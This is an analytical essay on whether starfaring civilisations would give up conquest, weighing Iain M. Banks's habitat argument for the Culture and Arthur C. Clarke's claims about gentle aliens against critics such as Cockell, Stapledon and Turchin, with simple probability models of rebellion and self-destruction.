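# Do advanced civilisations outgrow conquest? Banks, Clarke and the predictability of value change

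## What would it mean to predict the values of an advanced civilisation?

The British science fiction writers Iain M. Banks and Arthur C. Clarke put into their novels, and argued in essays, the idea that civilisations tend to outgrow conquest. On this view, a society able to live among the stars would usually have stopped seizing other people's worlds, and it might well have become kinder or come to see life and mind as worth protecting.

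Banks (1954–2013) was a Scottish novelist whose Culture books (1987–2012) follow an interstellar society of some thirty trillion people who have everything they need. SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* stresses how unusual this was, since most space opera depends on empires and fights over scarce resources, and the Culture has neither within it. Clarke (1917–2008) wrote *Childhood's End* and co-wrote the script of *2001: A Space Odyssey* with its director, Stanley Kubrick. He also chaired the British Interplanetary Society and proposed the geostationary communications satellite in 1945. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke, Arthur C* describes him as central to post-war science fiction, especially for his optimism about technology.

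Their reasons differ. Banks argued in *A few notes on The Culture* that life in self-sufficient ships and habitats would break the hold of states and corporations. Clarke (1968) thought in *When Earthman and Alien Meet* that murderous species would destroy themselves long before they reached anyone else.

Banks opens by reminding readers that the Culture exists only in his mind and theirs, so it is fair to ask how literally to take all this. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) distinguishes scenarios offered for entertainment or symbolic weight from speculation meant to be judged on its plausibility. Much of the Culture is there for the story, such as the glands that secrete drugs on command. But Banks plainly meant it when he wrote that "our currently dominant power systems cannot long survive in space", and Clarke's essay is a magazine article about what contact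 might really be like, so both make claims that can be right or wrong.

### Technological maturity

An "advanced" civilisation here means one that has reached technological maturity, having gained close to all the technological capabilities that physics allows. The reason to expect any civilisation to get there is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that a civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as research and development do not effectively stop. Bostrom names two ways this could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort achieves it, or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do. If the conjecture holds, the order of discovery matters little in the end, because a neglected capability is either obtained in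 another way or becomes so easy to obtain that a tiny effort is enough.

Bostrom notes that having a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or using it at all. Two civilisations could therefore have the same capabilities and live quite differently.

Bostrom (2024) writes in *Deep Utopia* that human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at technological maturity. A mature society could presumably edit aggression out of its members, or edit obedience in. Its character would then depend heavily on what its members wanted just before they gained that power, or on what the people in charge of the editing wanted. Those wants are what a forecast of values is supposed to predict.

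Maturity is also a much higher bar than starflight, though discussions often conflate the two. Clarke thought humans might have the technology for interstellar travel within a few centuries. Banks's Culture has about nine thousand years of history and still makes important technical advances. A prediction about all starfaring civilisations therefore covers some very young societies, and an argument that works for mature civilisations may not work for them.

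### Values and behaviour

A society's values are the things it cares about for their own sake, as distinct from how its circumstances lead it to behave. Clarke pointed out that Earth has no jewel, spice or drug valuable enough to justify conquering a world, since visitors could manufacture anything they wanted at home. If he was right, that would explain why no invasion fleet arrives, but it wouldn't tell us what the civilisation that never sent one values. Clarke compared the situation to that of beehives, which humans mostly leave alone unless they have a very good reason to interfere, and leaving a hive alone isn't evidence that they hold bees in high regard.

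A society can also fight without having turned cruel. In Banks's account, the ships and habitats of the Culture voted on whether to go to war with a rival power, the Idirans. The minority, the Peace faction, declared itself neutral, and many of its members stayed away afterwards because the majority would not renounce the future use of force. The majority fought because it judged war necessary in that situation, and nothing in the account suggests that it had stopped caring about other people.

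One way to distinguish a society's values from its circumstances is to ask what it would do if conquest became useful again. Clarke considered a similar case, in which the last survivors of an ancient race drift into the Solar System with their supplies nearly gone after aeons of travel. He argued that even they would do better to cooperate, because the Moon and the asteroids hold all the raw material they could need, and Earth intercepts only one part in two billion of the Sun's radiation. This argument still rests on the visitors' interests. It may be enough for a planet worried about invasion, but unlike a forecast of values, it would no longer hold if those interests changed.

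### Four predictions that often run together

"Advanced civilisations will be peaceful" can mean at least four things: that they will not conquer, will not expand, will be actively kind, or will revere life or mind. A civilisation could fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the next.

Conquest means taking control of places or peoples against the will of those already there. Expansion is a broader term that means spreading to new places and using their resources, whether or not anyone lives there. A civilisation that sent out self-copying machines with a strict rule against touching inhabited systems would in time take over every lifeless star within reach without conquering anyone.

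A civilisation that keeps to itself need not be kind. Banks's novels include old species that have gone into "insular retreats to contemplate who-knows-what". These species don't conquer anyone, but they might also let a plague run its course on a neighbouring world when they could easily have cured it.

Kindness towards people is also different from reverence, which means treating life, mind or wilderness as something to protect and foster rather than as a resource. A civilisation might heal and feed every people it met, yet sterilise mossy planets to make room for them. Banks's Culture would object, since it regards terraforming, the remaking of planets to suit settlers, as ecologically unsound and builds its habitats mostly from comets, asteroids and other debris.

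Reverence for life would not guarantee that the first prediction holds. In *Aliens*, Peter Turchin, who looks at contact through the study of social and cultural evolution, imagined visitors who hold all life sacred. Appalled at how humans manage the Earth, they cut the human population to 500 million all at once.

Neither Clarke nor Banks held all four predictions in a simple form. Clarke argued against conquest and hoped that gentleness would prove useful for survival, but he thought we should expect visitors sooner or later, so he did not predict that every civilisation would stay at home. Banks doubted that any sophisticated culture would want to spread everywhere, yet his own Culture is scattered thinly across the galaxy and has a department, Contact, whose good works let its citizens feel useful. The prediction of no conquest assumes the least about a civilisation's character, since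 a merely indifferent civilisation would fulfil it. Evidence for it therefore gives little support to the predictions about kindness and reverence.

### What a prediction has to specify

The prediction that advanced civilisations will be "nicer than us" is too vague to be informative, because it would be hard to get wrong. A useful prediction specifies which value will change, what it will change towards, and a mechanism that would cause this change even in societies unlike our own. Without a mechanism, the prediction is only an extrapolation from the history of a single species.

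Timescale is a problem for Banks's claim, which he makes for "the long run" without giving a figure. A galactic tyranny of any age would be compatible with what he wrote, because a defender could always say that more time was needed.

A prediction also needs a defined scope, such as all advanced civilisations or most of them. Clarke wrote that in a galaxy of a hundred billion suns everything conceivable will happen at least once, and he called insanely malevolent invaders only the least plausible of the possible visitors. That is a claim about most civilisations, so one violent species would not refute it, though it would refute a claim about all of them. A claim about "most" also needs a unit of measurement, because most civilisations could be peaceful while the others held most of the inhabited territory.

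A forecast can be useful without describing the future in full. Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree, and on his view we have some of it if we can rule out a single scenario or show that one assignment of probabilities is less reasonable than another. If anyone could support the claim that conquest is less likely among starfarers than among the states of human history, that claim would be a prediction in this sense.

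### Convergence and path dependence

The distant future can be easier to predict than the near future, so we might be able to say something about the morals of the next million years even if nobody can predict those of the next century. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position one hour into her journey may be anyone's guess, but who will predictably have arrived after five hours. The example works because the traveller has a destination, and it is disputed whether values have one.

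Convergence means that societies with different starting points come to hold the same or similar values. Path dependence means that a society's later values depend lastingly on its starting point or on accidents along the way. Bostrom imagines re-running human history and asks whether the Industrial Revolution would have come at the same time and place, or at all, and whether technology could at some points have permanently taken a different path. The same thought experiment applies to values. History could start again with the descendants of solitary hunters instead of social apes, or the other side could win some early war. If the resulting civilisations still care about much the same things by the time they reach the stars, values converge.

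Banks expected convergence. He wrote that the way of life of people who have lived in space for generations would be "independent of the initial social and economic conditions" behind it. The Technological Completion Conjecture is also a convergence claim, but it is about capabilities. It doesn't support convergence in values, which needs a separate argument. Even if societies' values did converge, they might converge on ruthlessness.

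Agreement by itself is weak evidence of convergence. In *The Many Galaxies*, a late part of Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), a single intelligent world has spread its race and culture throughout each of a few galaxies. A visitor who arrived late in such a galaxy might wrongly conclude from the shared culture that all civilisations develop towards it, when the galaxy's values were path-dependent and came from whichever world set out first.

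### Stapledon and the Soviet precedent

Stapledon, a British writer whom Clarke greatly admired, anticipated the whole discussion, though he was gloomier than his successors. *Star Maker* follows a disembodied traveller through the history of the cosmos. Worlds that survive their early crises grow into utopias, and the saner ones are often content to stay within their own planetary systems. But a few very highly developed worlds go mad and become convinced that they must spread their own culture. They approach their neighbours with sincere goodwill and end up waging wars of extermination across the galaxy. In *The Many Galaxies*, the most common kind of galactic society is one whose worlds developed separately, then slaughtered one another and built vast empires.

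Soviet science fiction writers were far more confident. Turchin, who grew up in the Soviet Union, recalls that they usually assumed any civilisation advanced enough to travel between the stars would also be socially and ethically advanced, and therefore communist. Friendship between the two sides was never in doubt, so the suspense came from how they would manage to understand each other.

A clear case is "The Heart of the Serpent", a 1958 story by the palaeontologist Ivan Yefremov. A human crew meets an alien ship in deep space and discusses "First Contact" (1945), by the American writer Murray Leinster, in which both crews need an elaborate protocol to stop either ship from following the other home and destroying its planet. According to the plot summary in Inventaire's *The Heart of the Serpent*, Yefremov's characters reject the premise, partly because they believe a planet would have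 to be at peace with itself before it could become spacefaring. SF Encyclopedia's *Yefremov, Ivan* calls the story an ideological reply that attributed such suspicions to alienation under capitalism. Kremenchutskyi (2025), in *The Novel Туманность Андромеды by Ivan Yefremov*, similarly treats Yefremov's best-known novel, *Andromeda*, as a manifesto for a communist humanity.

This prediction was fairly well formed. It had a direction, a very wide scope and a mechanism, which came from Marx's theory of history. But Turchin considers that theory thoroughly discredited. He also notes an equally optimistic belief from the opposing camp, that any advanced society will be democratic, free-market and benign. When each side expects advanced societies to share its own politics, both predictions deserve some suspicion. So does Banks's, because he declares a personal conviction that planned economies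 can be better than markets and sums up the society of spacefarers as "socialism within, anarchy without". But his mechanism concerns ships, habitats and the vacuum around them, and it could work whatever his politics were.

### Three routes from maturity to new values

Maturity might change a civilisation's values by changing its circumstances. People who no longer go short of anything, or who rely on one another for air, may over generations come to care about different things. Values might also change through selection among societies, if those with certain values die out or spread faster than the rest. Or they might change through better reasoning, if people who know more and think more clearly find that they can no longer defend some of what they used to want.

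Banks relies mainly on circumstances, which can change behaviour in ways that are easily mistaken for a change in values. Clarke's self-destroying species are an example of selection. The violent ones disappear, so those that remain are more peaceful on average, although no surviving society has changed its values. Selection could as easily favour the aggressive, depending on what kills societies and what helps them spread. Of the three mechanisms, only better reasoning closely fits the word "outgrow". It would produce convergence only if there is something for careful reasoners to agree on, and it would have to change how people act as well as what they think. Maturity might make that last step easier, since people who can alter their own nature could give themselves the temperament to act on their conclusions.

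## Why did Banks expect societies living in space to give up conquest?

Banks set out his reasons in "A Few Notes on the Culture", an essay that his friend and fellow science fiction writer Ken MacLeod posted to Usenet for him in August 1994. The essay describes how his invented society works and why he thought something like it could come about. The Culture began when ships and habitats from seven or eight humanoid species formed a loose federation, because they needed one another's support to stay independent of the states and companies they had come from. Its citizens include people and conscious machines, the cleverest of which, the Minds, run the starships and the large habitats. The Culture has no money and nothing we would recognise as law.

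Most of Banks's argument is about governments losing control of their own people. His conclusion about conquest follows because a state that can't hold on to the habitats it built will have at least as much trouble holding on to someone else's.

### From territory to habitats

Banks argues that power on a planet means controlling a surface, along with the resources on it and the routes across it. He thinks a species that evolves on land gets its whole way of thinking from this, and that a swimming or flying species would think rather differently. On land, a government can surround a rebellious town, besiege it and storm it, so the larger force usually wins.

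A habitat in space has to supply nearly everything for itself. Once it can, a distant government has few supplies left to cut off, and if the habitat has engines, it can leave. Banks grants that habitats are fragile because they are surrounded by vacuum and depend on complicated life support. But a government that attacks one risks destroying it, along with the economic contribution that made it worth controlling.

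A government might still destroy one habitat to frighten the rest, but Banks argues that killing rebels produces more of them. He says a state that rounds up and kills a hundred will have two or three hundred by the end of the day. He makes an exception for "the most dedicatedly repressive hegemonies", using "hegemony" to mean any state or corporation with superior force. With that exception, he concludes that rebellion becomes easier once living in space is commonplace.

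How well this protects a habitat depends on what the hegemony wants. A hegemony that wants taxes has good reason to spare a rebellious habitat, but one that sees the habitat as a military threat, or its people as heretics, can achieve its aim by destroying it. Fragility also makes threats more effective, because people who know that one missile could kill them all may decide to obey.

Easier rebellion helps bad rebels as well as good ones. Banks calls the people who break away "the progressive elements", but a self-sufficient habitat could also secede to keep slaves. The American Civil War began with a secession of that kind, as the planetary scientist Ian Crawford notes in *Brightening the Skies* (2022), a chapter on the political risks of settling space.

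### Winning every time and winning once

Banks admits that this early struggle is when things could most easily turn out differently, and he assumes that the hegemony has already won at least once. But he argues that the opportunity will recur, and that repression has to "win every time" while the rebels "need only triumph once". His claim that the outcome does not depend on starting conditions rests largely on this argument, which, if correct, means that a harsh beginning only delays the result.

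Suppose, for illustration, that a subject habitat has a 5% chance of breaking free in each century, and that once free it stays free. The chance that it is still subject after *n* centuries is 0.95 to the power *n*. After 60 centuries that is a little under 5%, so about 95% of such habitats would be free. A smaller chance only slows the process, so at 1% a century, reaching the same share would take about 300 centuries.

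The result changes if hegemonies can recapture free habitats. If *e* is the chance per century that a controlled habitat escapes and *r* is the chance per century that a free one is recaptured, the free share, *F*, settles where escapes balance recaptures. Then *e*(1 − *F*) = *rF*, so *F* = *e*/(*e* + *r*).

| Escape per century | Recapture per century | Free in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | never | all |
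| 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 33% |

If habitats under outside rule are as likely to break free as free ones are to be retaken, only half the habitats are free at any time, however long we wait, and a typical habitat changes hands repeatedly. Rebels who have won must then defeat every attempt to retake their habitat to stay free.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of escape stays the same, although a government that survives one rebellion may learn how to prevent the next. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how values and institutions could become permanent, describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure themselves for another twenty, and then for another forty. Suppose the chance of escape is 5% in the first century and halves in each century after that. The chance of ever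 escaping is then just under 10%, even with unlimited time. This reverses Banks's asymmetry, because the hegemony only needs to keep winning until its control is secure.

### What could make freedom permanent?

The best answer in Banks's essay is the federation. The table's figures assume that each habitat stands alone, but a hegemony facing ten allied habitats has to take all ten. If each had a separate 5% chance of falling in a given century, the chance of all ten falling in the same century would be about one in ten trillion. The true chance would be far higher, since a single fleet might defeat the whole alliance. Still, a free movement that keeps founding new habitats is much harder to wipe out than a single rebel ship.

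Distance might also help protect rebels. Crawford's earlier paper, *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), suggests that political union between stars may be hopeless unless messages can travel faster than light. Ships in Banks's novels do travel faster than light, so distance protects his rebels less than it would protect real ones. Distance protects hardly anyone within a single planetary system. Crawford points out that a message takes at most 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas one from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787, when the American states drew up a common constitution.

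Permanent freedom could also come from what international relations scholars call defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than taking it. Forethought suggests that if this is true of star systems, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. Conquest would then stop even if nobody's values had changed. But tyrannies would be just as safe as free societies, and the result would depend on who got there first, which is the opposite of what Banks predicted. His habitats also seem hard to defend, since an attacker can easily wreck them.

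A society could instead keep its freedom through continued effort. Norman argues in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the novels, that the structures which free the Culture's citizens could also serve an empire, and that the Culture constantly examines itself to prevent this. Banks similarly says that education must regularly remind the Culture's citizens that their easy life is no "ground-state of nature" and needs maintenance. This is sensible, but it makes freedom depend on each generation continuing to care about it, which the physics of space can't guarantee.

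The biggest problem for Banks's argument might be a regime that can design its new citizens' preferences. Forethought notes that such a regime would not need to watch its people, because it would know that they would never rebel. Banks's rule about rebels multiplying depends on ordinary human resentment, which the regime could remove before anyone was born.

### Socialism within, or tyranny within

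The argument so far has been about who can control whom, but Banks also predicts that life in a habitat would change people's values and behaviour. They would always know that they rely on one another, and on their machines, to stay alive. Over generations, he thinks, this would change how they regard property and each other. They would become closely knit at home while dealing quite casually with other habitats, which is what he meant by "socialism within, anarchy without".

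Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, starts from the same facts and expects nearly the opposite. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty*, he argues that people who depend so heavily on one another are easy to control, and that space will nurture "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive". In *Liberty and the Limits to the Extraterrestrial State* (2009), he accepts that lethal surroundings push people towards collective arrangements, but he thinks these will erode liberty, most obviously where somebody controls the oxygen. His *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* lists isolation and self-sufficiency among the things that encourage tyranny, so he doesn't expect distance to help.

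These two views are compatible because Banks's strongest point is about a habitat's relations with an outside power, while Cockell is concerned with relations between the people inside and whoever runs the air supply. A habitat could win its independence and then become a dictatorship, and the self-sufficiency that kept out the old empire would also keep out rescuers.

In *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*, the political scientist Julian Waller agrees with Cockell, at least for the near future. He uses the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that unhappy members of a group can leave, complain or stay loyal. Settlers can't leave, and where mistakes kill, their neighbours may treat complaints as a danger to everyone. Waller also expects settlements to inherit the chain of command of the missions or companies that found them. But he is writing about groups of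 tens or hundreds of people, and he thinks the pressure may ease somewhat as leaving becomes difficult rather than impossible. Banks had in mind a much later stage, with many habitats and generations of experience. Waller could be right about the first settlements without refuting Banks, provided that early habits of command don't last.

Competition for settlers might help to end tyranny in space colonies. According to Crawford, the space advocate Robert Zubrin argues that people won't emigrate to a tyrannical colony if they could choose a free one. That may restrain a colony that needs newcomers, but children born there don't get to choose, and a colony that can raise or build its own workers has little need to attract emigrants.

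Cockell proposes designing settlements so that they are hard to dominate. Space Settlement Progress' *Freedom Engineering in Space* gives the example of spreading out oxygen production so that a despot can't seize a single plant. This seems a good idea, but somebody has to value freedom enough to pay for the extra machinery before the settlement is built. A company that prefers one big plant with controlled access will found a different sort of society. If the design of life support matters this much, the long-run result depends on starting conditions.

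The "anarchy without" has its own dangers. Crawford summarises the political scientist Daniel Deudney's fear that independent colonies would fight over resources and might even steer asteroids at one another. The threat of war could then push free governments into repression at home. Crawford agrees about the danger and would place every colony from its foundation inside a federation that guarantees its people's rights. Banks's habitats do federate, though loosely. He gives reasons why they would be hard to rule, but independent neighbours can still go to war, and his essay gives much less reason to expect peace between them.

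### Room for thirty trillion

Banks also gives a reason why habitat-builders wouldn't want other people's land. Most of the Culture lives on Orbitals. Each is a ring about three million kilometres across, with land and sea on its inner surface, that orbits a star and spins once a day. The spin provides gravity and the cycle of day and night.

Banks's figures are consistent. A ring ten million kilometres round and a thousand wide has an area of ten billion square kilometres, about twenty times the surface of the Earth. Banks gives it a maximum of 50 billion people, or 2.5 billion for each Earth-sized area. That fits his remark that the Culture would consider Earth, which then had about six billion people, overcrowded by a factor of about two.

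A civilisation that can build Orbitals would gain nothing by invading Earth for living space. The matter in one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, with room for 75 trillion people. The Culture's 30 trillion could live on 600 of them, which would take about 0.4 of an Earth to build. They wouldn't have to break up a planet, because Banks reckons that the debris in an average solar system would almost always be enough for at least one Orbital. The debris from 600 systems would therefore house the entire Culture, and the galaxy has something like a hundred billion stars.

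Banks acknowledges that Orbitals may be impossible to build, because the forces involved might exceed what atomic bonds can bear. This does little to weaken the general point, since the strain on a ring spinning to produce Earth gravity grows with its radius, so smaller habitats would be under far less strain.

Population growth is a bigger worry. By convention, each person in the Culture bears one child, which is possible because people there can change sex, so the population grows slowly. If it grew at 1% a year, it would be about 21,000 times larger after a thousand years, and housing it would take about 8,400 Earth masses instead of 0.4. The Culture has plenty of room partly because its people choose to have few children. A society might also want matter for things other than housing, since resources help with almost any goal.

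The Culture's attitude to wilderness shows the same mixture of values and convenience. It would consider dismantling a planet for building material "delinquent", and Banks says that wild places should be left alone when it is "so easy to build paradise in space from so little". Clearing away debris for building material also protects the new Orbital from collisions, an efficiency that delights the average Mind. The Culture has a kind of reverence for wilderness, but it gives up very little by leaving it alone. Banks doesn't say whether it would still spare a mossy planet if the alternative were overcrowding, so we can't tell how much it cares.

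### Would a machine get bored?

A society with plenty of living space could still expand for its own sake. In principle, it could release self-copying machines, often called Von Neumann machines, that spread until they had used up everything within reach. Banks asks what the point would be, or, as the Culture would put it, "where is the fun in that?" He argues that interest comes from moving from the unknown to the known. A universe full of identical copies would have nothing left to discover, so he thinks any self-respecting AI would find the project mad and, worse, boring.

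He is probably right about the Minds, but "any" is a strong claim. In *In Praise of Boredom*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He treats it as something another species might or might not evolve. Even in humans it is selective, and he notes that we wouldn't want to get bored with breathing. A machine could feel much the same way about copying itself.

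The psychologist James Danckert and the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou (*In search of boredom*, 2023) propose that human boredom helps regulate mental engagement by signalling when we have strayed from the level that suits us. A similar signal might be useful to any mind that learns, because repeating an experiment wastes time once there is nothing left to learn from it. This gives Banks some support. But a machine whose only goal was to make copies would need curiosity only until it had found the best method, and after that it would do better to continue copying. A simpler device might have no experiences, in which case it could not feel bored.

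Colonists could fill the galaxy with a million different societies, each more interesting than the bare rock it replaced. Banks's objection applies only to expansion that fills the universe with identical copies.

Banks has another safeguard, against self-copying machines. They occasionally appear in his galaxy, usually by accident, but he thinks they would not last long against "beings possessed of a more rounded wit", who would rather adjust the machines' software and make friends with them. This assumes that such beings are already nearby, stronger than the machines and willing to intervene. That is reasonable in a galaxy full of older civilisations, but the first civilisation to arise would have nobody to stop it.

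### Designed minds and altered people

The case for a kind future is weaker than it looks in the novels, and Banks himself gives many of the reasons. Other AIs design the Culture's AIs to want to live, to experience and to understand, and to find their own thinking rewarding. A few turn out badly, and the Culture offers them redesign, a smaller role or a restricted exile. So his remark about self-respecting machines describes the kind of machine the Culture tries to make.

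Living in space might make people cooperative, but the Culture doesn't rely on that alone. Nearly all its people are genetically altered to have greater intelligence and control over their own nervous systems. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* argues that resentment has little chance to become a habit when everyone can produce the right mood at will. Banks calls the Culture's people a species with "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry", a description he expects readers to find hard to believe. The Culture also diverts would-be tyrants into elaborate games and assigns each murderer a drone that follows them for life to prevent a second killing.

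The Culture was also lucky. Banks says that its formation was much more troubled than its later manner suggests, and that by "a chance of timing" it then found the galaxy relatively quiet. He never told the story of those early years. When Roberts (2014) asked how much conflict there was in the Culture's history, he answered, "A lot, probably. I've never worked it out." He also called the Culture "more of a symbol, not a blueprint" and said he had so far resisted the urge to explain how it got there (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011). This is a serious gap in the forecast, because the hegemonies had their best chance of winning in those early years.

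Banks gave the Culture other features because his fiction needed them. He told Roberts that he first invented the Culture to solve a plot problem: he had a formidable mercenary and wanted him to work for the good guys. Gizmodo's *Iain M. Banks explains why the Culture will never end* quotes him calling it "a self-conscious decision" not to finish the series by destroying the Culture. Its nine thousand years of success are therefore not evidence that such a society would last.

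Banks was openly doubtful about humans and would have bet on the cynics. In *In conversation with Patrick Ward* (2008) he said that a species like ours could get there only through genetic manipulation, which was one reason he had not made the Culture our future. Gizmodo's *Iain M. Banks* quotes his suggestion that we find the genes for xenophobia, if there are any, and knock them out, though he thought inventing benign AIs might be enough. He told Roberts that humans as they are seem "essentially incapable of achieving any practical utopia", meaning a society run for everyone's benefit, whatever its level of technology.

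Yet he also told Ward that highly advanced capitalism would produce the Culture "whether it likes it or not", and that we would get to something like it eventually. These positions are hard to reconcile, but the essay claims independence only from initial "social and economic conditions", not from biology. On one reading, then, living in habitats would wear down any political system but might not make an aggressive species peaceful, and the forecast covers only species that are decent enough to begin with or willing to alter themselves.

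Much of the Culture's kindness, then, is built in. The habitat argument gives some reason to expect that distant rulers will lose control and that people who share an air supply will learn to cooperate. It might also explain part of the design, since people who depend on a machine for oxygen have good reason to make it benevolent. But for that purpose, a Mind would only need to be kind to its own passengers, not to strangers on a planet a thousand light years away.

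## Why did Clarke expect starfaring species to be gentle?

Banks gave reasons why people in space might treat their own companions well, while Clarke was concerned with how they would treat strangers. Clarke's "When Earthman and Alien Meet" first appeared in the January 1968 issue of *Playboy*, according to the bibliography in *Arthur C. Clarke* (Westfahl, 2018). He also published it as "When the Aliens Come" in his collection *Report on Planet Three and Other Speculations*.

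Most of the essay is about how humans would react to alien relics, signals or visitors, and Clarke discusses the visitors' motives only near the end. He quotes a half-serious list of what aliens might want to tell us, by Solomon Golomb, a professor at the University of Southern California: "Help! Buy! Convert! Vacate! Negotiate! Work! Discuss!" Clarke adds "Serve!" from a short story by Damon Knight, in the sense of serving humans as food.

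Clarke thought malice the least plausible motive, but ruling it out doesn't rule out conquest, because several other items on the list could also lead to it. Missionaries might invade for converts, settlers for land and slavers for workers. Clarke also retells an invasion without malice from Stapledon's *Last and First Men*, in which Martians who worship hard objects carry off Earth's diamonds and ignore the soft-bodied humans wearing them.

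### What would an invader want?

To his point that invaders could make Earth's treasures at home, Clarke adds that they could probably turn any chemical element into any other.

Clarke's figure of one part in two billion for the share of sunlight that reaches Earth is about right. Earth presents a disc to the Sun with a radius of about 6,370 kilometres, at a distance of about 150 million kilometres. Dividing the area of that disc by the area of a sphere whose radius is that distance gives about one part in 2.2 billion. Anyone who seized Earth for its energy would be fighting billions of people for a tiny fraction of what the Sun radiates into empty space.

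Clarke also thought that alien bodies would be so unlike ours that visitors probably couldn't live here. Turchin is less sure, and in a comment beneath his essay he calls Earth "a piece of prime real estate", because other carbon-based species might need similar conditions. A reader called JayMan replied that for every such planet with a technological species there are probably a hundred without one, so colonists would do better to avoid the "scorpion's nests". The hundred is a guess, but if it is roughly right, Clarke's conclusion holds even if he was wrong about biology.

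The argument works less well for things whose value depends on where they came from. Clarke imagines beings who collect solar systems as a child collects stamps. A collector wants the original, so a copy made at home would not be enough. A copy of a holy place would not satisfy believers either, and nobody can manufacture the conversion of an existing people.

Clarke also couldn't rely heavily on the difficulty of the journey, because he believed that star travel was fairly easy. He pointed out that a slow voyage to the stars takes no more energy than a flight to the nearest planets, and that immortal travellers wouldn't mind the wait. He even considered an invasion without ships, as in Fred Hoyle's *A for Andromeda*, where a radio signal carries the genetic blueprint for an alien being. Clarke thought this a little far-fetched but scientifically possible. If conquest could take as little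 effort as sending a signal, even a poor prize might be worth taking.

Clarke compared humanity with a beehive partly because we can sting. Humans have 100-megaton bombs, he wrote, so even an advanced supercivilisation might hesitate to tangle with us. But a fast enough ship is itself a weapon. At a tenth of the speed of light, a thousand-tonne ship carries about as much energy as a thousand of those bombs. Like a hive's stings, our bombs could help against visitors who want to take something from us, but they would not be much use against visitors who want to destroy us.

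Clarke asks what the bees in a hive know of their keeper. Presumably they know very little, although the keeper moves them about and takes their honey. A civilisation could control Earth in much the same way, and Clarke admits that we might never know.

The most troublesome exception is a species desperate for a new home. In 1968 Clarke argued that even the last survivors of a dying race would do better to cooperate with us, but he soon became less confident. In *The Panic Broadcast* (1970), Howard Koch's book about Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, Clarke allowed that a benevolent and intelligent race that had lost its planet might have no alternative to conquering another solar system, "or at least think it had no alternative" (quoted in Testerman Sci-Fi Site's *Arthur C. Clarke Quotes*).

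Clarke considered this unlikely, but it is a bigger concession than his remark that everything conceivable happens somewhere in the galaxy. That remark allows for the occasional monster, but the refugees are not monsters and have the same values as before the disaster. They could become conquerors solely because of a judgement, possibly mistaken, about what they need.

### Surviving one's own weapons

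Clarke's other main argument was that any race able to cross interstellar space "must first have conquered its own inner demons", because those that had not would have destroyed themselves. He had made much the same point before, writing that "one cannot have superior science and inferior morals" and that the combination is "unstable and self-destroying", as our own species was proving. Today in Science History's *Arthur C. Clarke Quotes* lists the first remark as coming from page 156 of *Voices from the Sky*, a collection first published in 1965.

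In his remarks for Koch's book, Clarke says that very high intelligence would go with higher moral values, because intelligence without them destroys itself. This is the same argument about survival, although the claim without its reason could suggest that clever beings see moral truths that others miss.

For this self-destruction filter to work, a species has to gain the power to destroy itself well before it can travel to other stars. Nuclear weapons were 22 years old when Clarke wrote, and he thought starflight might be a few centuries away. If the dangerous period lasts 300 years, a species with a 1% chance of destroying itself each year has about a 5% chance of surviving. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, the chance of surviving is about 74%, so the filter removes only about a quarter of such species.

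Clarke didn't claim to know how harsh the filter was. He wrote that we can't definitely rule out that too much brain, like too much armour, is an evolutionary accident that kills its owners. He thought one benefit of detecting other civilisations would be learning that somebody had got safely through a nuclear crisis. He assumed that such survivors exist when he described them, but nobody has yet found one.

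In a 1974 interview with *The Christian Science Monitor*, which Today in Science History quotes, Clarke also feared that growing populations would strip the Earth of its resources, and that this might end in nuclear war. With the accessible coal and oil gone and the metals scattered, nobody could build a second technological civilisation. Each planet would get only one attempt, which would make the filter severe. It would also change what the filter selects for, because a species could survive by being thrifty with its resources and still be ruthless towards its neighbours.

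The American astronomer Carl Sagan told a similar story in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He suggests that on many worlds, intelligent beings discover that science can save and take lives on an unprecedented scale, and they quickly build "world-altering contrivances". Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and pass safely through what Sagan calls the time of perils. Others, less lucky or less prudent, perish.

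In Sagan's version, a species could survive without conquering Clarke's inner demons if its institutions were strong enough to restrain its violent impulses. This is easier to believe than a general improvement in character, but it supports a weaker conclusion, because rules against destroying one's own planet need not protect anyone else's. The inference from survival to virtue also weakens the more that survival depends on luck.

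### What does the filter remove?

A species can be violent at home, towards its own members, or abroad, towards other species. The filter acts mainly on violence at home, because it ruins the only planet a young species has. Suppose 300 species reach the dangerous period, 100 of each of three types, with invented but plausible chances of survival.

| Type of species | Number at the start | Chance of survival | Survivors | Share of survivors |
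|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent at home and abroad | 100 | 10% | 10 | 9% |
| Peaceful at home, aggressive abroad | 100 | 50% | 50 | 45% |
| Peaceful at home and abroad | 100 | 50% | 50 | 45% |

As Clarke expected, the filter removes most of the species that fight among themselves. Their share falls from a third to about an eleventh. But more than half of the survivors would still attack strangers, compared with two-thirds at the start. Making the filter harsher on civil violence would hardly lower that proportion. Even if every species that was violent at home died, the survivors would be evenly split between conquerors and gentle species.

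Most survivors from this starting mix would be gentle only if aggression abroad were dangerous too. Even if all the civil warriors died out, the united conquerors' survival rate would have to fall from 50% to about 6% or less for gentle species to make up 90% of the survivors.

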